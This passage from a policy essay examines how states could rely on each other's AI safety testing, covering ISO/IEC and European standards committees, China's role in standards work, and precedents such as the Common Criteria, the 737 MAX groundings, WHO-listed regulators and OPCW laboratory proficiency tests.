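The ISO and IEC rules, as quoted by GlobalSpec, a website that sells standards, list travel and experts' time among the costs of standards work. Suppose an expert who costs an employer $100,000 a year spends one day a week editing a standard for three years, and travels to two meetings a year at $3,500 each. The time costs $60,000 and the travel $21,000. Online meetings can save the travel money, about a quarter of the total, but a ministry or university in a poor country would still lose the expert for one day a week.

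An early presentation by ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 lists 22 voting members, none of them from Africa or Latin America, although Kenya, South Africa, Argentina and Mexico were observers. By December 2020, ISO counted 31 voting members. A list of voting members from around 2024 includes the national bodies of five African countries (the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Egypt, Rwanda, Uganda and Zimbabwe) and one Latin American country, Ecuador. Brazil is not on that list, but it abstained on several resolutions at Versailles, which suggests that it had a vote by then.

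SC 42 says a third of its members are from developing countries, but that figure includes observers as well as voting members. None of the 27 renewed editorships went to an African or Latin American expert. The only officer from either region is a South African who represents ISO's committee on language and terminology in a joint group.

Attendance at JTC 1 is similar. Of the 28 voting members at its May 2024 meeting in Darwin, Australia, only South Africa, Zimbabwe and Brazil were from Africa or Latin America (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). South Africa and Zimbabwe also attended the November 2025 meeting in Chengdu, where Tanzania was an observer, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1.

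Joining SC 42 has given more countries a say over finished drafts, but countries in Europe, North America and East Asia still do most of the writing. India is the main exception, with two renewed editorships and candidates to edit three of the six new projects that SC 42 put to a ballot at Versailles.

### Europe's committee and presumption of conformity

Companies that sell AI in Europe may pay more attention to JTC 21, the joint AI committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, because its standards can have a legal effect that SC 42's standards don't have on their own. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for a standard that supports the EU's AI Act. JTC 21 drafts it, national bodies vote on it, and the Commission checks whether the text covers what the law requires. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

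From then on, if a company follows the standard, authorities must assume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they can show that it doesn't. This is called a presumption of conformity. A company may instead prove compliance in another way, but few will want the extra work if a recognised standard exists.

CEN and CENELEC have members in 34 countries: the 27 EU states, Britain, Iceland, North Macedonia, Norway, Serbia, Switzerland and Turkey. A European standard needs 55% of the votes cast, and the countries in favour must have at least 65% of the combined population of all the countries voting. Germany, France, Italy and Spain could therefore block a standard that the other 30 countries supported. In SC 42, the same four countries would have only four of 49 votes.

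American and Chinese standards bodies have no vote in JTC 21. Google or Huawei can still take part through staff in Europe whom a national body accepts as experts, but a Kenyan company without a European office can't easily do the same. That company would still have to follow the resulting rules to sell high-risk AI in the EU.

SC 42 and JTC 21 share some projects. Their work on the functional safety of AI systems goes to a joint ballot that also includes an IEC committee on industrial control. On a shared project, France can vote in both SC 42 and JTC 21, while China can vote only in SC 42. Sharing work spares experts from writing the same standard twice and makes it more likely that a company can meet both committees' standards with one set of documents.

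The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025, but JTC 21 missed the date. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC agreed to let some delayed drafts be published after a successful enquiry, without a final vote. Skipping the vote saves months, but national bodies lose their last chance to reject a text that changed after the enquiry.

### The ITU and NIST's early drafts

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a UN agency with 194 member states. Companies can pay to join its standards work and submit proposals, but governments have the final say on standards that affect regulation. For these, the ITU first asks its member states whether a study group may consider approval, and at least 70% of those that reply must agree. The study group can then approve the text only if no member state at the meeting opposes it. In November 2025, the ITU began such a consultation on sharing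 data between computers at the edge of future networks.

The ITU can use a quicker procedure for more technical texts, in which it publishes a draft for a last round of comments and approves it if nobody raises a serious problem. The study group on future networks recently used this procedure for requirements on using big data and AI in developing countries.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) suits governments that have a telecoms ministry but few AI researchers, because their diplomats can object to a draft standard without having helped write it. Any government present can also block a standard that has regulatory consequences, even if it does so to protect its own surveillance industry. Since the ITU works mainly on telecommunications, its approval would be weak evidence that a test for dangerous biological knowledge is any good.

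NIST influences standards before a committee starts drafting them. In March 2025 it announced a pilot for "zero drafts". NIST staff take comments from anyone, write a first text, and offer it to a standards committee as a starting point. The planned subjects include testing AI systems and documenting models and datasets.

A good early draft can save a committee a year of argument. It also gives its writers an advantage, because others have to explain why they want to change the text. NIST accepts foreign comments on its drafts but decides which to use, and its AI institute has a mandate to secure American dominance of international standards. SC 42 can still rewrite or reject NIST's drafts, but a country without the staff to write a competing draft would have to respond to NIST's.

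The American plan for documenting models overlaps with much of the model description framework that has a Chinese editor. The US had objected to that framework five months earlier. There may be good technical reasons for a different text, but both countries evidently want to write the first version of the form developers use to describe their models.

### Does China capture AI standards?

Some Western politicians and officials warn that China is taking over international standards by sending more experts and proposals than anyone else. China's industry ministry did set targets in 2024, when it issued guidelines calling for the country to help develop at least 20 international AI standards by 2026 and to publish at least 50 national and sector standards.

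According to SESEC, Chinese experts had led 6 of SC 42's published documents by December 2025 and were leading 5 more in development. SC 42 had 40 published documents and 61 active projects in September 2025, so Chinese experts led about 15% of the published documents and 8% of the active projects. The six published documents are two full international standards, two technical specifications and two technical reports.

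China's share of the editorships that SC 42 renews hasn't grown either. China held 1 of the 11 renewed in October 2020, according to the history of SC 42 published by ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), and 2 of the 27 renewed in 2024. These figures leave out newly appointed editors, so they may miss some recent growth.

Sources differ on how many SC 42 leadership posts Chinese experts hold. SESEC reports that they convene the working groups on data and on computational methods, and also provide the secretary of the computational methods group. SC 42's plan, which is three months older, lists an American as convenor of the data group and no secretary for the computational methods group. The posts may have changed between the two documents, or one of the documents may be wrong. Even on SESEC's figures, China would have three officer posts, fewer than Ireland.

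Other countries might also judge Chinese proposals by their origin. The six proposals for new projects at Versailles allow a rough comparison.

| Country of proposed editor | Subject | Objections | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Describing machine-learning models | 2 | 7 |
| India | Removing identities from training data | 1 | 1 |
| India | Reliability of AI systems | 3 | 3 |
| India | Quality of AI-generated data | 4 | 4 |
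| South Korea | Documenting ethical implications | 2 | 2 |
| Japan | Teams of humans and machines | 0 | 1 |

Two of the Indian proposals drew more objections than the Chinese one, so the objections don't suggest special hostility to China. The seven abstentions are harder to explain. Some delegations may have wanted to avoid taking sides between the United States and China, or they may have found the outline weak. All six proposals went to a ballot. At least the Chinese proposal and the Indian one on AI-generated data seem to have become projects, since SC 42 lists both subjects among its new areas of work.

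Counting projects can understate a state's influence when some projects matter far more than others. China leads SC 42's guidance on the risks of generative AI, which may affect safety practice more than several technical reports on computing. An editor's influence has limits there too, because the other members can reject the final text.

China's treatment of international standards at home is a stronger reason for concern. Between July and December 2025, its national plan grew by 64 AI standards to 344. That month, SESEC's observers heard experts in a Chinese working group discuss a national standard on the risks of generative AI. The drafters, from Alibaba Cloud, also contribute to SC 42's guidance on the subject. They intended to borrow its framework but replace most of the technical specifications with ones suited to China. Many of the experts wanted to publish the Chinese version before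 the international one.

The result would not count as an adoption of the ISO text, even though Chinese experts lead the work on it. A foreign company that followed the international guidance could still have to redo much of the work for China. Foreigners also have less say over the national version. Siemens was the only foreign company that helped develop the first two parts of China's national standard on large AI models, which cover general requirements and testing.

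China has good reasons to adapt foreign standards, since its laws and language differ from Europe's. The EU does something similar when it writes its own standards for the AI Act. But SC 42's standards are less useful for settling disputes between rivals if each tests by a different national version. WAICO could spread the Chinese versions among its members without any vote in SC 42. The figures so far are consistent with China having a solid but limited role in international standards and building its own set in case it needs them.

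### Whose risk?

ISO/IEC 23894, SC 42's guidance on managing AI risks, shows how a standard can pass a fair vote and still favour one approach to regulation. It builds on ISO's general guidance for businesses, which defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", meaning the objectives of the organisation managing the risk. The EU's AI Act instead defines risk by the likelihood and severity of harm.

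Suppose a company sells an AI tool that decides which hospital patients a doctor sees first. Hospitals use it for a million patients a year, and a fault seriously injures 100 of them. If the company expects to pay each injured patient $20,000 in compensation, the fault costs it $2 million, or 1% of its $200 million in yearly sales. A company concerned only with its finances could call that a small risk, but a regulator that counts injuries would not.

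ISO/IEC 23894 encourages organisations to consider effects on people and society, and a responsible company would make patient safety one of its objectives. But the standard's definition of risk leaves that choice to the company. This suits countries such as the United States, where most federal guidance on AI risk is voluntary, better than countries whose laws protect patients regardless of a company's objectives. SC 42 inherited the definition, without any need for vote-rigging, from ISO's general risk guidance, which grew out of an Australian and New Zealand standard for ordinary business risks.

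Other countries have responded by adapting the text. JTC 21 is writing a separate European standard on AI risk that focuses on health, safety and fundamental rights. China's 2025 standard on assessing risk management drew on the ISO description of the process but added its own risk levels and a way to calculate them.

If A's institute reports that a developer has followed ISO/IEC 23894, B learns that the developer went through a recognised process. To find out whether patients are safe, B also needs to know which objectives the developer chose and how many injuries it would accept.

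## How states accept each other's results, and stop accepting them

Even if states A and B use the same standard, B has to decide whether to repeat A's tests. Under mutual recognition, states or their institutions agree in advance to accept each other's results. Governments have done this for decades in computer security, measurement and aviation.

The members first agree on which tests and products the arrangement covers and adopt a shared method. Experts from existing members then examine a newcomer's work, usually by watching it being done, and if they are satisfied, the newcomer goes on a public list. Buyers can check the list without knowing anything else about the newcomer. Members re-examine each other every few years, and can suspend a body that no longer meets the requirements or remove some of its tests from the list.

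Re-examination matters because an institute can get worse soon after it joins. Suppose A's institute tests ten dangerous models a year and wrongly passes 10% of them. The day after its review, a new minister starts to interfere and the rate rises to 50%. By the next review, four years later, the institute will have passed about 20 dangerous models instead of 4. B would notice sooner if it reran a few of A's tests every year.

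### The Common Criteria

The closest precedent for AI is the Common Criteria, a shared method for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls. A developer hires a licensed laboratory to test its product. A national certification body checks the laboratory's work and issues a certificate, which other countries recognise under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA).

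The arrangement has two kinds of member, and Common Criteria lists 18 of each.

| Region | Issue certificates and accept them | Only accept them |
|---|---|---|
| Europe (with Turkey) | France, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Spain, Sweden, Turkey | Austria, Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Greece, Hungary, Slovakia, Ukraine, United Kingdom |
| Asia | India, Japan, Malaysia, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea | Bangladesh, Indonesia, Israel, Jordan, Pakistan |
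| North America | Canada, United States | – |
| Oceania | Australia | New Zealand |
| Africa | – | Ethiopia |

Seven of the nine states with their own seat in the Network issue certificates under the Common Criteria arrangement, Britain only accepts them, and Kenya does neither. China and Russia have national standards based on the Common Criteria but don't belong to the arrangement. The arrangement therefore shows that a fairly varied group of states can rely on each other's security tests, but not that the United States and China would rely on each other's.

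CCRA's *Time criteria required to transfer from a Certificate Consuming Participant* (2006) requires a state that wants to issue certificates to first spend two years as an accepting member. The members wanted newcomers to gain experience of running a certification scheme before being assessed. The state then undergoes a "shadow certification", in which experts from existing issuers follow its staff as they certify a real product. Poland joined in December 2018 and became an issuer in February 2023, just over four years later.

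The applicant must also describe any national laws that affect its certificates. Under the shadow procedure in CCRA (2004), it must state that no law gives its scheme or the products it certifies an unfair advantage. A similar statement would be useful in AI. CAISI, for example, would have to explain how its duty to secure American "dominance" of standards fits with treating foreign models equally.

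Members can also give up their issuing status. Britain helped found the arrangement in 1998 but stopped issuing certificates in 2019. In a notice in Common Criteria's *News and Events*, its cyber security agency explained that evaluating individual products mattered less and less to overall security, and that British demand for certificates was limited. New Zealand gave up its issuing status in 2021 because Australia was doing most of the work in their joint scheme. Neither country had failed an assessment, so B can't infer from a country's place in the right-hand column that its testers are bad.

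### A cap on what members accept

Common Criteria certificates often state an assurance level from 1 to 7, which describes how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product. At level 1, the laboratory mainly checks that the security functions work as described, while level 7 requires a mathematical proof about the design. A higher level gives more reason to believe the developer's claims, but those claims may be modest.

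Members recognise each other's certificates only up to a certain level. According to Common Criteria's *Certified Products*, recognition can extend to level 4 if the product meets a collaborative protection profile, which is a list of requirements and test activities written by an international group for one type of product. Without such a profile, it stops at level 2. If Germany certifies a chip at level 5 without a profile, Canada only has to treat the certificate as level 2.

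Until 2014 the general cap was level 4. The members lowered it when they moved to shared profiles, which CCRA's *Vision Statement* presents as the way to get comparable and reproducible results. More thorough examinations depend more on the examiner's judgement, so a foreign government must take more on trust. A smaller group of European countries accepted each other's smart-card certificates up to level 7.

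AI institutes could copy this. Members might accept each other's scores from automated hacking tests, but keep the right to repeat a three-week attempt to get a model's help with a pathogen. But the thorough test is the one B most needs and is least able to run.

States have continued to recognize each other's Common Criteria certificates despite at least one serious miss. In 2017, researchers in the Czech Republic found that a widely used family of Infineon chips generated weak encryption keys, although Germany's security agency had certified the chips. Estonia had relied on tests it hadn't run, and had to block the digital certificates on about 760,000 identity cards. Germany still issues Common Criteria certificates, which is reasonable because one miss is little evidence of how often a certifier is wrong. But the case does show that a false pass can harm the states that rely on it.

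### Recognising measurements and laboratories

National measurement institutes recognise each other's work more narrowly. Under their 1999 arrangement, known as the CIPM MRA after the International Committee for Weights and Measures, recognition covers only the quantities, ranges and uncertainties in an institute's public entries, according to CIPM's standard wording. Other members might accept an institute's voltage certificates between 1 and 10 volts but none of its chemistry certificates.

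To get an entry in the public database run by the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), an institute normally takes part in comparisons, which work much like laboratory proficiency tests. Other institutes in its region then review its claim, and the other regions review it after that, according to COOMET's *Calibration and Measurement Capabilities (CMCs)*. In November 2026 the database held 26,446 entries from 263 institutes, according to BIPM's *Calibration and Measurement Capabilities*.

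The United States, China, Russia and Iran all belong to the treaty behind this system. It probably helps that nobody gains much by misreporting a voltage. It also helps that BIPM is a third party with its own equipment. It takes a portable voltage standard to national laboratories and compares it with theirs, and 31 countries and economies have taken part so far. BIPM also calibrates instruments for institutes that can't afford the best equipment. In 2025 it calibrated 54 resistance standards for 13 institutes, including those of Costa Rica, South Africa and Tunisia.

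AI has no equivalent of the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM). A neutral body could in principle take the same sealed test to each institute in turn, perhaps using abilities planted in a model, but the United States and China would both have to let that body in first.

An institute can also lose one entry and keep the rest. The database "greys out" entries that are no longer valid, so everyone can see which certificates still count. Old entries are still a problem, because an institute's staff and equipment may have changed since the original comparison. The chemistry and biology reviewers are rechecking every entry from 2015 or earlier to stay within a ten-year cycle. According to the working group's report, published by BIPM, they still have to write clear rules for greying entries out.

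Accreditation bodies have a third arrangement. A national body accredits a laboratory, other accreditation bodies evaluate the national body, and a global organisation recognises the regional groups that organise these evaluations. The global organisation for laboratories used to be ILAC, the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation. On 1 January 2026 the Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated replaced both ILAC and its sister organisation for certification, IAF, and merged their arrangements into one, according to UKAS's *Using the ILAC MRA Mark*. IAF (2026) promised that existing accreditations would remain valid.

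The new organisation recognises six regional groups, two of them African, and IAAC's *international recognition* says that each must be evaluated every four years. Recognition has levels, and an accreditation body first shows that it is competent in general, then that it is competent in activities such as testing.

B should check what the recognition covers and whom it binds before relying on this chain for AI. If A's accreditation body is already recognized for accrediting testing laboratories, it could accredit A's AI institute, and its foreign counterparts would then treat that accreditation as equivalent to their own. But the foreign evaluators may have watched it assess only laboratories that test water or steel. B's health ministry isn't a party to the arrangement, so it could still reject the report.

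### Article 39

European law does provide for foreign bodies that assess AI. Under Article 39 of the EU's AI Act, a foreign body may do the work of a European "notified body", an organisation that checks whether high-risk AI systems meet the Act's requirements. There are two conditions:

- the EU must have concluded an agreement with the body's country;
- the body must meet the requirements for European notified bodies in Article 31, or ensure an equivalent level of compliance.

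Article 31 requires independence from the developer and its competitors, enough competent staff, liability insurance and confidentiality. A foreign body that meets these requirements still can't apply until its government has concluded the agreement.

The EU has mutual recognition agreements with countries including the United States, Japan, Australia and Switzerland, but they cover only listed kinds of product, and none appears to include AI systems under the AI Act yet. Under the Act's preamble, the Commission should pursue more such agreements.

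In any case, Article 39 would not get A's pathogen test accepted. Notified bodies assess only certain high-risk systems, such as some that identify people from their faces, and AI in products such as medical devices. The developers of most other high-risk systems check their own compliance, and the Commission supervises general-purpose models.

A private testing company can do without an agreement by founding a subsidiary in the EU and applying to a member state. Britain's main standards body, BSI (no relation to the German security agency of the same name), did this with its product certification business, moving much of the work to the Netherlands before the post-Brexit transition period ended in December 2020. British notified bodies then lost their EU status, even though their staff were as skilled as before. A Kenyan state institute could hardly copy BSI, because a government agency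 can't move to another country.

Swiss assessors of medical devices also lost EU recognition in May 2021, when the EU declined to update its agreement with Switzerland to cover new European rules on devices, after years of dispute over their wider relationship. Switzerland continued to accept European certificates. Recognition can evidently be one-sided when one party needs the other's market or products more.

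### Deals between AI institutes

The AI institutes have signed several agreements with each other, but none of the published ones appears to commit either side to accept the other's results. In April 2024 Britain and the United States agreed that their institutes would exchange staff and information and carry out at least one joint test on a publicly available model. That November, Britain and Singapore also agreed to cooperate on research and testing.

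In 2023, Singapore and the United States published a map showing which parts of Singapore's AI testing framework match which parts of NIST's guidance on AI risk. A company that has followed one can use the map to avoid repeating work for the other, but neither government has to accept the company's results.

CAISI and the British institute published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, so it doesn't show how either would treat a report it had no part in. It would be more informative if the British institute skipped one of its own tests because CAISI had already run it, and said so publicly.

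### The 737 MAX

Aviation shows how quickly regulators can stop deferring to a foreign authority. The regulator in a manufacturer's home country certifies each new aircraft design, and regulators elsewhere usually validate that decision after checking selected points. For Boeing aircraft, they relied on the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had a very strong reputation.

A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. Another crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157. In both crashes, a flight-control system called MCAS acted on false readings from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down.

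China's regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX the day after the second crash, citing the similarities between the two. The same day, the FAA told other authorities that the MAX was airworthy. On 12 March it said it had found no basis for grounding the aircraft and that no other authority had given it data to justify it. By then, regulators in much of the world had stopped relying on the FAA's judgment. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, after satellite data and evidence from the crash site strengthened the link between the accidents.

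| Regulator | Grounded the MAX | Cleared its return |
|---|---|---|
| China | 11 March 2019 | 2 December 2021 |
| Singapore | 12 March 2019 | 6 September 2021 |
| Australia | 12 March 2019 | 26 February 2021 |
| European Union | 12 March 2019 | 27 January 2021 |
| Canada | 13 March 2019 | 20 January 2021 |
| United States | 13 March 2019 | 18 November 2020 |

Rivalry can't explain why every country acted against the MAX. Singapore and Australia had no large airliner of their own to promote, and they acted only a day after China. But China was in a trade dispute with the United States and was developing a competitor to the 737, and Europe has Airbus, so rivalry may explain some of the timing, and perhaps why China took so long to let the MAX back.

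The regulators disagreed mainly about the burden of proof. The FAA wanted evidence that the crashes had a common cause before it grounded the aircraft. For the others, two crashes of a new model within five months were enough to ground it, and they wanted evidence that there was no common cause before they let it fly. A foreign regulator could ground the aircraft on that basis without knowing anything about flight-control software.

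The FAA looked worse after December 2019, when a committee of the US House of Representatives made public an estimate by the agency's own analysts. After the first crash, they had estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. The FAA had warned pilots and let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on new software.

In October 2019, a review panel with experts from nine foreign authorities, including China's, found that the FAA had not had a full picture of MCAS. Boeing had changed the system during development, and the FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. Foreign regulators were therefore largely relying on Boeing for MCAS when they thought they were relying on the FAA.

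The European regulator reviewed the redesigned MAX itself, flew its own tests, and said it would examine future American designs more closely. Canada set some conditions of its own, including a way for pilots to silence a distracting false warning. A US law of December 2020 limited what the FAA may delegate and made manufacturers disclose more about systems that act without a pilot's command. The FAA had already taken back from Boeing the job of approving each new MAX before delivery, and it began to return part of that job only in 2025.

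But when a panel blew out of a MAX in flight in January 2024, the FAA grounded the affected aircraft the next day and the European regulator adopted its order. Other regulators now seem quicker to check the FAA's approvals but still willing to follow its warnings. B should likewise check the approvals of A's institute but be willing to follow its warnings, since an institute has little reason to invent a fault in its own country's product.

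### What AI testing still lacks

The Common Criteria members can accept each other's work partly because their method changes slowly. They published a new version in November 2022, and CCRA's *Transition Policy to CC:2022 and CEM:2022* (2023) set out how long laboratories could still start work under the old one. AI tests become outdated faster. The leading models already scored almost the same on the mathematics benchmarks in CAISI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the Network's first joint guidance doesn't cover agents. Freezing the tests would keep results comparable but soon make them useless, so members would need numbered versions, each with an end date.

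AI products change even faster than the tests. Anthropic followed Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 after about three months, while a Common Criteria certificate stays on the active list for five years. A developer that makes a minor change to a certified product can keep the certificate by documenting the effect, but a major change requires a new evaluation. CCRA's *Assurance Continuity* (2021) also provides for reassessing an unchanged product, which is useful when attackers have developed new methods.

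A model can also behave very differently without a new version, as GLM-5.3 did when Japan's institute changed a few settings. A certificate for "GLM-5.3" would therefore mean little unless it specified the settings, the tools the model could use and any filters around it. Members would have to agree on which changes are minor. Correcting a typo in the model's instructions is probably minor and giving it internet access surely isn't, but most updates fall somewhere in between.

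Scope is the condition the institutes could meet soonest. They could use the measurement institutes' format to list what each of them can measure, such as "success rate on version 2 of an agreed set of hacking tasks, for models run through an interface, to within 5 percentage points". Other members would accept the measured rate and decide for themselves whether it was low enough. B can accept A's measurements much more easily than A's verdict that a model is safe, because B's hospitals and A's army may reasonably tolerate different levels of danger.

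This kind of entry would also be easier to suspend. After an incident, B could immediately stop relying on A's hacking results without first proving A wrong, and could keep using A's chemistry results. In return for recognition, A would have to share what it knew about the incident, including any internal estimate as bad as the FAA's.

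## Which design choices make treatment less unequal

AI institutes that agree to accept each other's measurements still have to decide which institutes qualify. A Kenyan institute could lose out in two ways. It might never get a chance to qualify, because nobody invites it or because it can't afford the equipment. Or it might take the same test as a British institute and fare worse, because its staff made more mistakes or because other states gave the same score less weight.

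Opening a test to everyone doesn't help an institute that can't afford to take part, and paying for training doesn't help one that passes but still gets no work. So it makes sense to judge a design both by which institutes can take part and by how they fare.

Unequal results aren't necessarily unfair. If institutes from poor countries fail more often because their staff have had less practice, B needs to know that. But B has no good reason to treat two institutes differently if they get the same score on the same test.

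### The WHO's list of regulators

Medicines regulators faced a version of B's problem long before AI testers did. A small country can't inspect every factory that makes its vaccines, so it has to choose which foreign regulators to rely on. For years the World Health Organization (WHO) pointed such countries to "stringent regulatory authorities", a label based mostly on affiliation rather than testing. A regulator counted as stringent if it had been a member, observer or associate of the International Council for Harmonisation before October 2015. Regulators and drug companies from Europe, Japan and the United States founded that body in 1990. South Korea and Brazil joined in 2016, too late to qualify.

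The WHO has replaced this label with "WHO-Listed Authority", which a regulator has to earn. WHO (2025) defines it as a national authority or regional system that meets the relevant requirements after benchmarking and a performance evaluation. The procedure is roughly as follows:

1. The regulator volunteers.
2. Assessors compare its laws, staff and procedures with a standard set of indicators. It has to reach at least the third of four maturity levels to go on.
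3. Assessors examine its actual work, for example by reading its files on approved medicines and watching its inspectors.
4. An advisory group makes a recommendation, and the WHO decides.
5. The WHO lists the regulator for particular products and functions.

Listing by function lets a regulator be listed for some of its work before it qualifies for the rest. South Korea's first listing for medicines covered functions such as inspections and laboratory testing, but apparently not the approval of new medicines (WHO, 2023). By August 2025 it covered every function, according to the WHO's regional office for the Americas (PAHO, 2025).

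The WHO's list began in October 2023 with South Korea, Singapore and Switzerland. In May 2024 the WHO approved 33 more authorities, most of them in the EU's network of medicines regulators. After it added Australia and Indonesia in December 2025, the list had 41 authorities from 39 countries (WHO, 2025).

| Region | Countries on the list, December 2025 | Newcomers from outside the old "stringent" group |
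|---|---|---|
| Europe | 32 | 0 |
| Asia | 4 | 3 (Indonesia, Singapore, South Korea) |
| North America | 2 | 0 |
| Oceania | 1 | 0 |
| Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean | 0 | 0 |

The reform let every regulator apply, but only three countries have gained a place that the old definition denied them. Indonesia is the most encouraging case, because the WHO calls it the first middle-income country to qualify with a standalone agency. ("Standalone" is probably there because of Bulgaria, which the World Bank still classed as middle-income when it joined as part of the EU's network.)

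Every authority in the old group has moved to the new list. The old group may have contained the best regulators, but assessors may also have been reluctant to fail a famous agency, or the indicators may describe how a rich country's regulator works. A list of passes can't distinguish between these explanations. The next applicants may help, since at least eight African regulators, including those of Ghana, Nigeria and Tanzania, had reached the third maturity level by 2025.

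Reputation can also become a basis for trust again while a new system is getting started. In July 2026 the WHO published a transitional list of regulators for medical devices. According to RAPS (2026), a professional society for regulatory specialists, the WHO based it on an existing list of recognised regulators and on membership of the management committee of an international regulators' forum. WHO (2026) describes the list as time-limited and leaves users to decide whether to rely on it. Such a list is reasonable for a year or two because buyers need some guidance, but the regulators on it have little reason to hurry the evaluations that might remove them.

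### An open test for chemists

India and Pakistan are missing from the WHO's list of medicines regulators, as The News International, a Pakistani newspaper, reported in a headline. Yet both countries have laboratories that the OPCW trusts to identify chemical weapons. A buyer who judged Indian testing only by the WHO's list would badly underestimate Indian chemists.

The OPCW uses designated laboratories to analyse samples from its inspections and from alleged attacks. Any laboratory in any member state may apply, according to OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*. The requirements are in OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026):

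- accreditation for analysing chemical warfare agents and related compounds;
- participation in at least three of the last five official proficiency tests;
- three A's, or two A's and a B, in its last three tests in a row.

The organisers put known chemicals into samples, seven of them in each of the two tests that began in 2025. A laboratory earns an A for identifying all seven with sufficient data, a B for six, a C for four or five, and a D for fewer. A laboratory that reports a chemical that isn't there gets an F, however many real ones it finds, presumably because such a mistake in real work could lead the OPCW to accuse an innocent state.

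B's hospitals would need the opposite emphasis, because they mainly worry that a dangerous model will pass. An organiser could adapt the rule by giving an institute three rounds, each with seven models that have planted abilities, mixed with harmless ones. An institute that earned three A's, or two A's and a B, would then have missed at most one of the 21 models with planted abilities.

| Institute's true false-pass rate | Chance of qualifying at the first attempt |
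|---|---|
| 2% | 93% |
| 5% | 72% |
| 10% | 36% |
| 24% | 2% |

The rule would reject nearly every institute whose false-pass rate is the highest B's hospitals can accept. It would also reject more than a quarter of institutes with a rate of 5%, even though they are good enough for B. A rich institute can try again, so a fair design would pay for a poor one to retry too. But unlimited attempts would let bad institutes qualify by luck. With ten separate attempts, an institute with a 24% rate would have more than a 20% chance of qualifying, so the organiser should publish earlier failures along with the pass.

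### Who passes the OPCW's test

OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2021) listed 24 laboratories in 21 states in August 2021. By March 2026 there were 29 in 24 states. The table shows the current list alongside the results of the most recent of these tests, which ran from October 2025 to March 2026. OPCW (2026) published those results with the laboratories named. The table leaves out unscored trial participants and the two laboratories that helped run the test.

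| OPCW regional group | Designated laboratories | Scored in the test | A | B | C or D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 14 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Asia | 10 | 11 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Eastern Europe | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Africa | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The two regions with the fewest designated laboratories have different problems. African laboratories are taking part in the test, with three scored and three more on trial, but none of the scored ones earned an A this time. In Latin America and the Caribbean, the problem is low participation, which better marking can't fix. Only one laboratory from the region's 33 member states took part.

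The test has also led to designated laboratories in states that Western governments would have been unlikely to pick as partners. China and Russia have two each, and Iran and Pakistan have one each. All six laboratories earned an A in this round.

Established laboratories can lose their standing too. The OPCW had temporarily suspended four of the 29, probably those in India, Japan, Poland and Romania, since they were the only ones whose ratings no longer met the rule. An African chemist can more easily respect a test if laboratories in long-standing member states such as Japan can fail it.

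But established laboratories have a small advantage. They help prepare the samples and review the reports, and can earn an A for doing so. A South Korean and a Spanish laboratory each got an A this way in the latest test. Both had received a B in the previous test, so a second B would have broken the rule.

The OPCW doesn't disclose which laboratories work on a particular case. This protects laboratories from prejudice, because a government that dislikes a result can't dismiss it as Iranian or American. But it also makes prejudice in the Director-General's choice of laboratories harder to detect. Outsiders can't check whether the Iranian laboratory, with its perfect score, has ever received a real sample. The OPCW could publish the number of samples sent to each region, perhaps some years later, without naming any laboratory.

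### What training has achieved

The OPCW has tried for years to get more African laboratories through the test. In April 2024 the forensic institute of Algeria's gendarmerie became the first African laboratory to gain designation since 2006, according to OPCW's *The Programme to Strengthen Cooperation with Africa on the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025). OPCW (2024) welcomed the institute as a way to diversify its network.

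Germany agreed in May 2023 to support the institute through a planned 41-month project, Diplomat Magazine reported. The designation came less than a year later. The tests take place about twice a year and a laboratory needs three good results, so the Algerians had probably begun to do well before the project could have made much difference.

According to OPCW (2025), the institute got a B in the second test of 2024, and in the next one it correctly identified six of the seven chemicals but received an F because it also reported one that wasn't there. It is not on the March 2026 list, presumably for that reason. Africa therefore seems to have had a designated laboratory for less than two years.

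Britain has funded another project since 2019, which aims to establish a designated laboratory in Africa. As part of it, the OPCW trained chemists from Kenya and Nigeria in March 2024 (OPCW, 2024). The laboratory of Nigeria's food and drug agency has since improved from a C to a B. With that B, it could qualify by earning an A in each of the next two tests. Kenya's laboratory took part as an unscored trial and identified three of the seven chemicals.

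Some of the failures look fixable. Tanzania's laboratory, also on trial, reported six of the chemicals but supplied sufficient data for none. Hungary's reported all seven but got a D for the same problem. Their chemists may be able to find the chemicals but not yet document them to the OPCW's standard, and a course on writing reports costs much less than a new instrument. A Moroccan police laboratory on trial got everything right.

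About 850 Africans from 46 states took part in OPCW training in the year to May 2025, in subjects ranging from customs control to treating casualties. OPCW's *Progress Made and Review of the Status of Implementation of Article XI* (2025) counts 17 laboratory courses worldwide over a similar period, with 209 participants from 58 states. It also lists laboratory projects in Africa and Latin America that Britain, Germany and Spain fund. One short-lived designation is a small result for this much effort, but most of the trainees weren't trying to qualify, and a chemist who can identify a nerve agent is useful in an emergency whether or not the laboratory has a certificate. The lesson for AI is that donors should plan to support an institute for several years after it first qualifies.

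### The same data for everyone

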